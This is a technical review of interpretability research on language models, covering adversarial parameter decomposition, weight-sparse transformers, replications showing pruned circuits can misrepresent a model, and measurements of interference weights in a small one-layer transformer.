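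### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Christensen and Riggs applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). In a toy transformer, they identified induction heads, which predict that B will follow A if it did earlier in the text. They also decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 Small. But they did not measure how well the decomposition holds up under the most damaging ablations, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

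Random ablations can greatly understate the worst case. Suppose 500 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.02 to a score and 500 others each subtract 0.02. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.2, but removing only the negative contributions raises it by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find masks that made its output match the original model's less closely than random guessing would.

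The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimizer that searches for the most damaging masks. The optimizer can weaken or remove unimportant subcomponents, within limits set by their importance values, but it can't change one with an importance of 1. The decomposition must keep its output close to the original model's under both these masks and random ones.

An unrestricted search over masks would be too strict, because it would count every idle circuit as important. In a network with circuits in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the optimizer could keep only the noise that pushes the output in one direction. To limit this, VPD makes the optimizer reuse its masks across many texts, so that it has to exploit systematic faults rather than coincidences in a single text.

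VPD also addresses subcomponents that do more than one job. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some did one thing when the input was strongly positive along their direction *V* and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two would not reduce a penalty on the number of important subcomponents, since one or the other would be needed just as often. VPD adds a penalty of about *n* log₂(1 + *n*) for a subcomponent that is important on *n* tokens in a batch. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent important on 1,000 tokens and about 8,970 in total for two important on 500 tokens each, so splitting now reduces the penalty slightly.

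Finally, VPD is designed to limit how much the network's computation depends on the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents leave out. It assigns the remainder an importance of zero on every input, so the optimizer can remove it, and a separate penalty keeps it small.

### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Each layer has two MLP matrices and four attention matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it copies from them. Across the four layers, these 24 MLP and attention matrices contain about 28 million of the parameters. The researchers did not split the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back.

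The decomposition allowed 38,912 subcomponents. Because each is a rank-one matrix, storing them all takes only about 120 million numbers, whereas APD, which stores a full copy of the weights for each component, would have needed about 1.1 trillion. About 10,000 subcomponents stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million.

| Layer | Neurons | Live subcomponents | Important per token |
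|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 | 205 |

An average token thus needs about 2 percent of the live subcomponents. Each subcomponent has at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them have fewer than 790,000 in total, less than 3 percent of the numbers in the 24 matrices.

There are fewer live subcomponents than neurons, even though many subcomponents are in attention. Layer 1 has 386 live subcomponents in attention and 462 in the two MLP matrices, compared with 3,072 neurons. Linsefors, who co-wrote the VPD paper, uses counts like these to argue against superposition among neurons. However, layer 1 is a poor example because the VPD paper describes its decomposition as "somewhat pathological".

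The number of live subcomponents does not seem to depend on how many the researchers allowed. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive each time. (This count is lower because it includes only subcomponents that are active at least once in a million tokens.) Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every latent available. The stable count is some of the best evidence that VPD finds structure in the network, since a method that only divided up the data would use the extra subcomponents.

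The evidence on splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder dictionary, 57 percent of the latents had more than one close match in a larger dictionary, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For VPD the figure was 2.7 percent. But VPD's subcomponents vary a good deal from run to run, and those with no match also lower this percentage, so the low figure may not mean that VPD splits less.

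### How much the loss rises

If the importance values are right, the model should work almost as well without its unimportant subcomponents. It gets noticeably worse:

| What remains | Loss in nats | Fall in the probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 1% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 12% |
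| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 21% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 27% |

Using only the 205 or so important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, or 8.5 percent. The original model reached that same loss after about 12 percent of its training. The limit for the earlier neuron counts was a 2.9 percent rise, so VPD would need more subcomponents to meet that standard.

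The most damaging ablations are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to search for them, changing only the remainder and subcomponents that were supposed to be unimportant. They measured the damage by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. After 20 steps, the divergence was 0.83 nats, which means that the tokens the original model predicted typically lost more than half their probability. The divergence was 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 nats after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so after 320 steps the model's predictions were far worse than random guesses.

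It is unclear how serious this is. A thorough enough search can always exploit harmless noise, so complete robustness is not the goal. But robustness would let researchers combine their explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text. If all other subcomponents can be kept or removed in any combination without changing these outputs, the two sets together should still explain both, and researchers could build up an account of the whole model this way. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness this requires or whether their decomposition has enough, but they expect that substantially more is possible.

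VPD's results were more consistent than those of transcoders in a related test. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output did well in the condition they were trained for, sometimes better than VPD, but the rise in loss was 3 to 20 times as large in the other condition. They had apparently learned to correct one another's errors as well as imitate the MLP layers. VPD's results hardly changed between conditions. It uses the model's own weights and nonlinearities, so it has less opportunity to learn a different computation.

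### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that supports this prediction under both random and adversarial masks, and found a set of 150. On average, 205 subcomponents are important per token, which would make about 600 across these three tokens, so this prediction needs about a quarter of them.

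One of the two strongest paths begins at "princess", where subcomponents in layer 0's MLP detect that the word is female. Attention in layer 3 copies this information to the next token, "lost", and raises the probability of "her". Removing the last subcomponent on this path from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other path begins at "lost" and runs through the MLP in layer 2, which responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

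Some parts of these paths serve more than one purpose. One subcomponent in layer 0 is important for female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, particularly scientific ones. The query and key subcomponents in layer 3 are important on almost every token, so the model seems to pass on the word's gender through a general mechanism for copying from the previous token.

Without random or adversarial masks, the same search found a circuit of six subcomponents, nearly the same ones as on the two main paths. This circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and also works for "The lady lost". But when the optimizer could vary the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but not to suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model supports. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete,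 since the probability it gives "her" fell to 0.443 under the same test.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much circuit research, because most researchers remove everything outside a circuit at once. It may therefore apply to the subject-verb agreement circuits of about 200 neurons. Those circuits passed tests of faithfulness and completeness, but neither test involved removing the other neurons in the most damaging combination.

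For "The prince lost", the search found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions among the 150 for the princess. The path that carries femaleness was absent, and the smallest circuit for the prince instead contained subcomponents that are active for both sexes, though more often for men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only that circuit, the model predicted "his". The model thus seems to predict male pronouns unless something indicates a woman. Different inputs can apparently share much of a circuit, and researchers need this reuse to combine explanations of single texts.

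Changing a subcomponent can also have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in layer 2 that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". When they replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", the model began to write surprised faces. They had chosen emoticons because the model has subcomponents devoted to them. Standard finetuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Still, the edit shows that at least some subcomponents can serve as separate parts of the model.

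### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

VPD's training loss includes penalties that directly encourage sparsity. At the end of training, these penalties totaled 0.22 per token for about 205 important subcomponents, or about 0.001 each. Training therefore tends to mark a subcomponent as unimportant if removing it raises the reconstruction error by less than about 0.001 nats.

As with a sparse autoencoder, many small effects could disappear in this way. Suppose 500 further subcomponents each improved the prediction of a token by 0.0005 nats. If their effects add up, dropping them all would raise the loss by 0.25 nats but lower the penalty by 0.5. The decomposition would then have an L0 of 205, although 705 subcomponents were useful. The measured rise in loss, 0.23 nats, is large enough for something like this to be happening, but it could also come from incorrect importance values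 on some tokens. The average doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they noted that even the smallest penalty should lead to the right decomposition in an ideal network, where idle mechanisms have no effect. For language models, however, the penalty's strength was one of the settings that needed the most tuning. This may be partly because training is difficult, but we would also expect it if subcomponents range gradually from essential to nearly useless.

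Some of the sensitivity in the earlier toy experiments arose simply because SPD's masks could fall slightly below zero, which reversed a subcomponent's effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the false splitting under strong penalties disappeared once they kept the masks from going negative.

The sparsity can't come entirely from the penalty, because the subcomponents have to add up to the model's weights and the output has to stay roughly the same under at least moderately bad ablations. SPD also found dense components in toy networks that had them. Decomposing a network of the same size with random weights would be a useful control. If it also needed only about 200 subcomponents per token for a similar loss of accuracy, the result for the trained model would be little evidence of what training does.

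The network that predicts the importance values has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It can also read later tokens as well as earlier ones. A list of 205 important subcomponents is a short description of what the model used on a token, but nobody has explained how the larger network determines which 205 are important.

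### Different runs find different parts

If a network had one true set of subnetworks, every run of the method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.52 for the input directions, but only 0.28 for the full rank-one matrices. That last figure was 0.01 before training, so the trained runs agree to some extent. Transcoders trained in the usual way, on each layer's activations, were more consistent, with similarities of 0.61 to 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output were slightly less consistent than VPD.

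Two runs can find the same mechanism but split it into different subcomponents. A mechanism that acts along two directions is a sum of two rank-one matrices, and there are many ways to choose them, just as there are many ways to draw perpendicular axes in a plane. If one run's axes are at 45 degrees to the other's, the matching rank-one matrices can have a similarity of only 0.5, even though each run's matrices add up to the same total. Grouping subcomponents that are active together should remove this kind of disagreement, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. The researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully, but the choice of axes does not seem to explain most of the difference between runs.

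Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a few parts could still be enough for any one token, as VPD's results indicate, but the particular parts it finds would be partly arbitrary. A researcher could still use them to explain or edit the model. But if a subcomponent for a dangerous behavior appeared in one run and not in another, it would be hard to tell whether the model had a separate mechanism for that behavior.

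### Attention, MLP layers and larger models

Some subcomponents are almost always active. In layer 1, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 percent. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens across most of the layer's six attention heads, the units that attend to earlier tokens in parallel. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. For this behavior, the subcomponent looks like a better unit than the head, even though it is active on nearly every token.

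Other attention subcomponents are more selective. Another query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". A query has an effect only if it matches a key, so this subcomponent's importance depends on other subcomponents at earlier tokens as well as on its own activation.

Each subcomponent in an MLP layer can feed all 3,072 of the layer's neurons, and a neuron's output depends on the sum of its inputs. If two subcomponents feed the same neuron, their effects may be impossible to separate. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated the extent of this problem by measuring how often pairs of subcomponents strongly feed the same neurons at the same time. In layer 0, most pairs hardly interacted, and much of the interaction was within groups that tend to be active together, but a few subcomponents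 interacted with almost all the others. Layer 1 had many more interactions.

The method is also easier to apply to simpler models, and it produced cleaner components and circuits from a two-layer model trained only on simple stories. A larger model might need many more subcomponents for each token. If the number grew by a factor of about 20, as the number of neurons does from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the model would need about 4,000 subcomponents per token instead of 205.

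## Networks trained to have few connections

If ordinary networks are too densely connected to decompose well, researchers can train networks that have few connections. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. They then looked for the small part of each model that performs a given task.

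### Keeping nearly all the weights at zero

The models are similar to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The models start dense and gradually lose connections over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

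The same limit applies to the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. A neuron with so few connections can't read a concept spread over hundreds of entries of the stream, so the limit favors storing each concept in a few entries. Gao and colleagues also mildly limited the activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at each point. They added one dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to store this information.

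### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch that, when off, fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream.

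An optimizer then adjusts the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

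Part of the 16-fold difference may come from the choice of nodes. In a dense model, a feature may lie along a direction that involves all 2,048 entries of the residual stream, so a neuron that reads only this feature would have 2,048 edges. In a sparse model, the same link might take a single edge. The result therefore shows that sparse models have much simpler circuits when the nodes are neurons and residual stream entries, but dense models might also have small circuits with other kinds of nodes.

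### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects where the string begins, with a positive activation on any opening quotation mark. Another distinguishes the type of mark, with a positive activation on a double mark and a negative activation on a single one.

In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key, so the token at the end of the string attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

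The end token's query is nearly the same on every input. To test whether they could treat it as a constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value on all their training text, not only on this task. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant provides about four-fifths of the query's reduction in loss, and the rest must come from variation that the simple description leaves out.

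The two neurons and two attention channels at the center of this circuit have 41 edges, of which the task uses nine. Someone could plausibly trace the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Tracing quickly gets harder as circuits grow. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested has six main channels with 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues left out components with another 1,217. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

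### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that scattered weights require.

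Larger models offer a better trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Each nonzero weight has more possible positions in the wider model. With ten times as many positions, the location of each weight can carry about 3.3 more bits of information.

Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect models of this kind to match frontier models. The method could still be useful for studying small models or narrow behaviors, but it is not a practical replacement for dense models.

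### Small circuits that mislead

A 2026 replication trained similar models on simple children's stories and tested them on three language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "him" and "her". On the third, choosing between a question mark and a period, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests showed that they could misrepresent the model.

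After a sentence opening such as "when Leo smiled," the model should predict "he". One test instead used a nonsense task, in which the correct answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The model had no reason to have learned this pattern, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about ten nodes. But 30 nodes can be chosen from 10,000 in more than 10⁸⁷ ways, which leaves a lot of room to create new behavior just by choosing which nodes to remove.

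Other circuits gave the right answers through a different mechanism from the full model's. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended to every token equally. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Some nodes also responded to different inputs after pruning. One switched from responding to male names to responding to female names, with the opposite sign.

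A circuit can also fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can choose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The replication ran pruning 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Runs that differed only in their random starting points could therefore support opposite conclusions about how the model works.

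Part of the problem came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so this step magnifies whatever is left. If 100 nodes each push slightly toward "him", a circuit with only five of them can look sufficient because the rescaling makes up for the other 95. Holding the rescaling at its original strength made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalize better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

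These results don't all apply directly to the original circuits. The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. When the replication used averages, its circuits for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes, but they may have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked some nodes on ordinary text and changed activations by hand to test their explanations. They acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard in which every supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it normally has.

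The replication based its warning on earlier studies, which had found that similar masks can make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. In a later discussion, one reader compared searching for such masks to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. Even if the search succeeded, the shape of a real screw could still be evidence of its purpose. That is true, but someone who found a piece this way couldn't conclude that it was made to be a screw. Similarly, showing that a model uses a pruned circuit requires other evidence.

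One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition reported seeing similar failures and recommended removing random subsets of nodes, or subsets chosen to cause damage, as VPD does. The replication tested the pruning method, so these failures are not evidence against sparse training itself. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size needs to be measured again with a stricter method.

### Describing one weight at a time

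Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally processes, without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write short rules describing those tokens.

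They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, then for a good rule, restoring the weight only on matching tokens should recover at least 0.0003 of this, and restoring it only on the other tokens should recover at most 0.0001. The rule may cover at most half of all tokens. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from", and it accounted for nearly all of the effect.

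| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that works on one new text sample | Rule works reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from the replication are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Most individual weights in a dense model have little effect, which makes their effects harder to measure. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

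Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The true share with a reliable rule may be higher than measured, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to properties such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the measured share by up to about 30 percentage points, but did not change the ranking of the models being studied. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and do not explain what it contributes.

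Neurons in a sparse model can also be more complicated than their labels suggest. One neuron responded mainly to numbers, so "detects numbers" was a fair label, but each of its nine nonzero input weights had a narrower role. Some mattered for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

### Training a sparse description instead

Sparse training produces a new network, so it can't directly explain an existing one. Other methods leave the network unchanged and train a description of it that has few connections. An ordinary sparse autoencoder limits only the number of active latents, each of which may still depend on thousands of earlier latents.

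Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two autoencoders together, one on an MLP layer's input *x* and one on its output *y*. The loss is

|*x* − *x*′|² + |*y* − *y*′|² + (λ/*k*²) Σ|*J*ᵢⱼ|,

with the squared errors averaged over the entries of each vector. *J*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent *i* changes as input latent *j* changes. The last term favors a few strong links over many weak ones. One link of strength 1 has the same sum of squares as four links of strength ½, but adds 1 to the penalty where the four add 2.

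Each autoencoder had an L0 of 32, meaning 32 latents were active on each token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 links could be nonzero on a token. In Pythia-410m, a dense language model with 410 million parameters, the new penalty greatly reduced the number of strong links. At a well-chosen penalty strength λ, the language model's loss was only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders, and the latents were about as easy to interpret. Stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse, mostly on the output side.

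Farnik and colleagues checked whether the derivatives also held for larger changes by lowering input latents by 1, when a typical activation was about 2.5. For 97.7 percent of pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted how much the output latent changed, so a weak derivative usually indicated a weak effect.

They also trained autoencoders on a transformer with random weights and found many more strong links. If this holds up, it suggests that training creates sparse connections in ordinary networks, which the autoencoders then find. But a reader of Farnik's summary of the paper pointed out that the number of links above a fixed strength depends on scale. If training only shrank an MLP's output to a tenth of its size, every link would become ten times weaker and fewer would pass the threshold, although the computation would be no sparser. Farnik agreed that sparsity is hard to measure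 here and suggested dividing by a quantity that reflects the strongest links. Without that correction, the comparison with random weights is only suggestive.

The method also covers one MLP layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues tested it only on older, ungated MLPs. The links it finds can differ from token to token, so an output latent could depend on three input latents each time it is active and still depend on thousands across all texts.

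### Fixed connections across a whole model

Drori, in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), tried to find connections that stay the same on every input. The method trains cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. It also learns a mask *M*, whose entries are 0 or 1, for the virtual weights *V* between latents:

*a*ₜ = σ(Σ *M*ₜₛ *V*ₜₛ *a*ₛ), summed over all earlier latents *s*.

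If *M*ₜₛ is 0, latent *s* never directly affects latent *t*. Zeroing entries of the mask can remove virtual weights that exist only because of interference. The loss has four terms. Two reward accurate reconstruction, with and without the mask; a third keeps the masked version faithful to the original model's computation; and the last penalizes the number of connections.

Drori tested this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, with 4,096 latents in each dictionary and 16 active at a time. The reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high even with every connection allowed, because each layer's latents received the errors from earlier layers. Many latents also never became active, but this happened with ordinary training too, so sparse connections were not the main cause.

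In the version that Drori examined most closely, a typical live latent had about 100 incoming connections. One latent, which was active on capitalized words after "of", had 169. Most came from latents that each detected "of" in a different context, although a single "of" latent would have been more useful. Splitting a feature across many latents in this way can therefore make connections look dense.

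Many of the connections made sense, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary latents would. Drori had not compared the two, and expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent. The experiment also took the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. It is too preliminary to be much evidence for or against sparse connections in ordinary networks.

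### Making a trained network sparse

A third approach starts from a trained network and removes connections while trying to preserve its behavior. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training models with up to 7 billion parameters under a penalty on attention connections. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4 percent of those connections, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. Sparsity in attention may therefore reduce performance much less than the experiments with sparse weights suggest. But the extra training could have created the simpler circuits, and the method did not make the MLP layers sparse.

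Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stayed closer to the original weights. They approximated each matrix as a product of two sparse ones, *W* ≈ *AB*. Each unit between *A* and *B* connects some of the matrix's inputs to some of its outputs. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with products that had about a third as many nonzero weights, the loss was 3.90 nats. Further training of the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A model they trained with the same number of nonzero weights from the start reached 3.45.

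The method needed less than 1 percent as much text as training the sparse model, not counting the text GPT-2 had already learned from. The circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuit hardly hurt its performance, perhaps because the model had never learned those tasks well.

These units are much less sparse than the neurons in the circuit for quotation marks. In one test, Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix with units that had half as many nonzero weights in total. If there were about 770 units, as their other experiments suggest, each had about 1,500 of 3,840 possible connections. Units that feed the same MLP layer often interact through its nonlinearity, as VPD's subcomponents do.

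Removing weights does not necessarily simplify the computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a transformer that classifies images and found that its weights became more modular but its computation did not. Across 100 image classes, changes in how well neurons distinguished a class were almost uncorrelated with changes in the number of weights in that class's circuit.

### Do ordinary networks use the same circuits?

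Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and also required the combined network to match the dense model's predictions when it switched from one model to the other partway through.

The researchers then changed one entry of the sparse model's residual stream that recorded the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a string with a single mark when the string had opened with a double one. A similar change to an entry that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model has directions that influence the same choices, but not that it computes those choices with the same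 few connections. The training was also designed to make the translation work.

The circuit for nested lists offers a more independent test. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had trained them to match the sparse one.

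This suggests that the two kinds of model sometimes use the same algorithm, but a network could compute an average over the text with four connections or with thousands. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, and dense models reach the same loss with far less computation, so there is no obvious reason why training would produce the sparse version. The experiments show that networks can do some tasks with very few connections, but these networks need more computation or are less accurate, by amounts that vary widely with the method. To find out whether ordinary networks also use very few connections, researchers have to measure those networks directly.

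## Interference and overlap between circuits in trained models

Circuits in an ordinary network may be hard to separate because they share dimensions of the residual stream, which creates false connections, or because they share components, so removing one circuit damages another. In an August 2026 note on interference weights for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured false connections in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model was small enough for them to test single connections on a billion tokens of text.

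### One layer with 331 million connections

The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They added back the transcoder's error so that the model's predictions did not change. They then multiplied out the matrices between all the units that can affect each other to get the virtual weights. These weights are fixed because the model never rescales its residual stream.

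| From | To | Route | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Scores of next tokens | Direct | 21 |
| Tokens and positions | Latents | Direct | 21 |
| Latents | Scores of next tokens | Direct | 17 |
| Tokens and positions | Scores of next tokens | Through four attention heads | 84 |
| Tokens and positions | Latents | Through four attention heads | 84 |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Which attends to which, in four heads | 105 |

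These weights outnumber the model's parameters by more than 100 to 1, so they cannot all vary independently. For example, the 256 numbers in a token's embedding determine its direct effect on the scores of all 4,096 possible next tokens. Training can adjust these numbers to get the common continuations right, but each adjustment also changes other scores.

### A large weight that only does harm

The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" is followed by "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

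Other parts of the model also favor the wrong token here. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" for the direct path as a whole (including the effect of the token's position), "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model can still predict the correct token, "E", because the three paths' scores are added together and "E" is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all of them.

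Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the predictions:

½ E[Var_*p*(*a*)].

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token. Var_*p* is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's probabilities *p*, and E is the average over text. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. It uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

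If a weight adds *a* to the score of only one token, which has probability *p*, the formula becomes ½*a*²*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3. The larger weight has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 nats on that text and the smaller one about 0.1 nats, roughly 500 times as much. Similarly, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but other paths keep the probability of "utions" low, so the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

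A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when experimenters remove it. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of "E" and the model gives "E" a probability of 0.3. Removing the weight would lower that probability to 0.14. This would raise the loss by 0.79 nats if the next token is "E" and lower it by 0.21 nats otherwise, so the weight helps on average only if "E" comes next more than 21 percent of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a great deal of text to determine which effect is larger.

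Olah and colleagues used the same measure in their toy model. It is also the most direct way to check a suspicious connection in a trained model.

### What effectiveness can and cannot filter out

Turner and colleagues could compute the effectiveness of all 331 million weights in a single pass over the text. Computing helpfulness also takes little computation for weights that lead directly to the scores, but a lot for the others, so they measured it on samples.

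Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other leading continuations are also in capitals. The sort works less well for a latent that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top. Sorting is unnecessary in other cases, such as a latent for Chinese text whose largest weights, to pieces of Chinese characters and the Chinese full stop, are very helpful.

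In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The harmful weights were in the middle of the range, mixed with helpful ones. A researcher who examines only the most effective connections will therefore find few false ones but miss many real ones.

Large weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel. One latent is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position affects this latent both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant amount. The latent distinguishes line breaks from other blank space through negative weights. It receives similar amounts of attention input from the surrounding code in both cases, but strong negative weights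 from the other kinds of blank space keep it inactive on them. These negative weights ranked high for effectiveness and helpfulness. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would have concluded that the latent tracks position.

### Many weak connections add up

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

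| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
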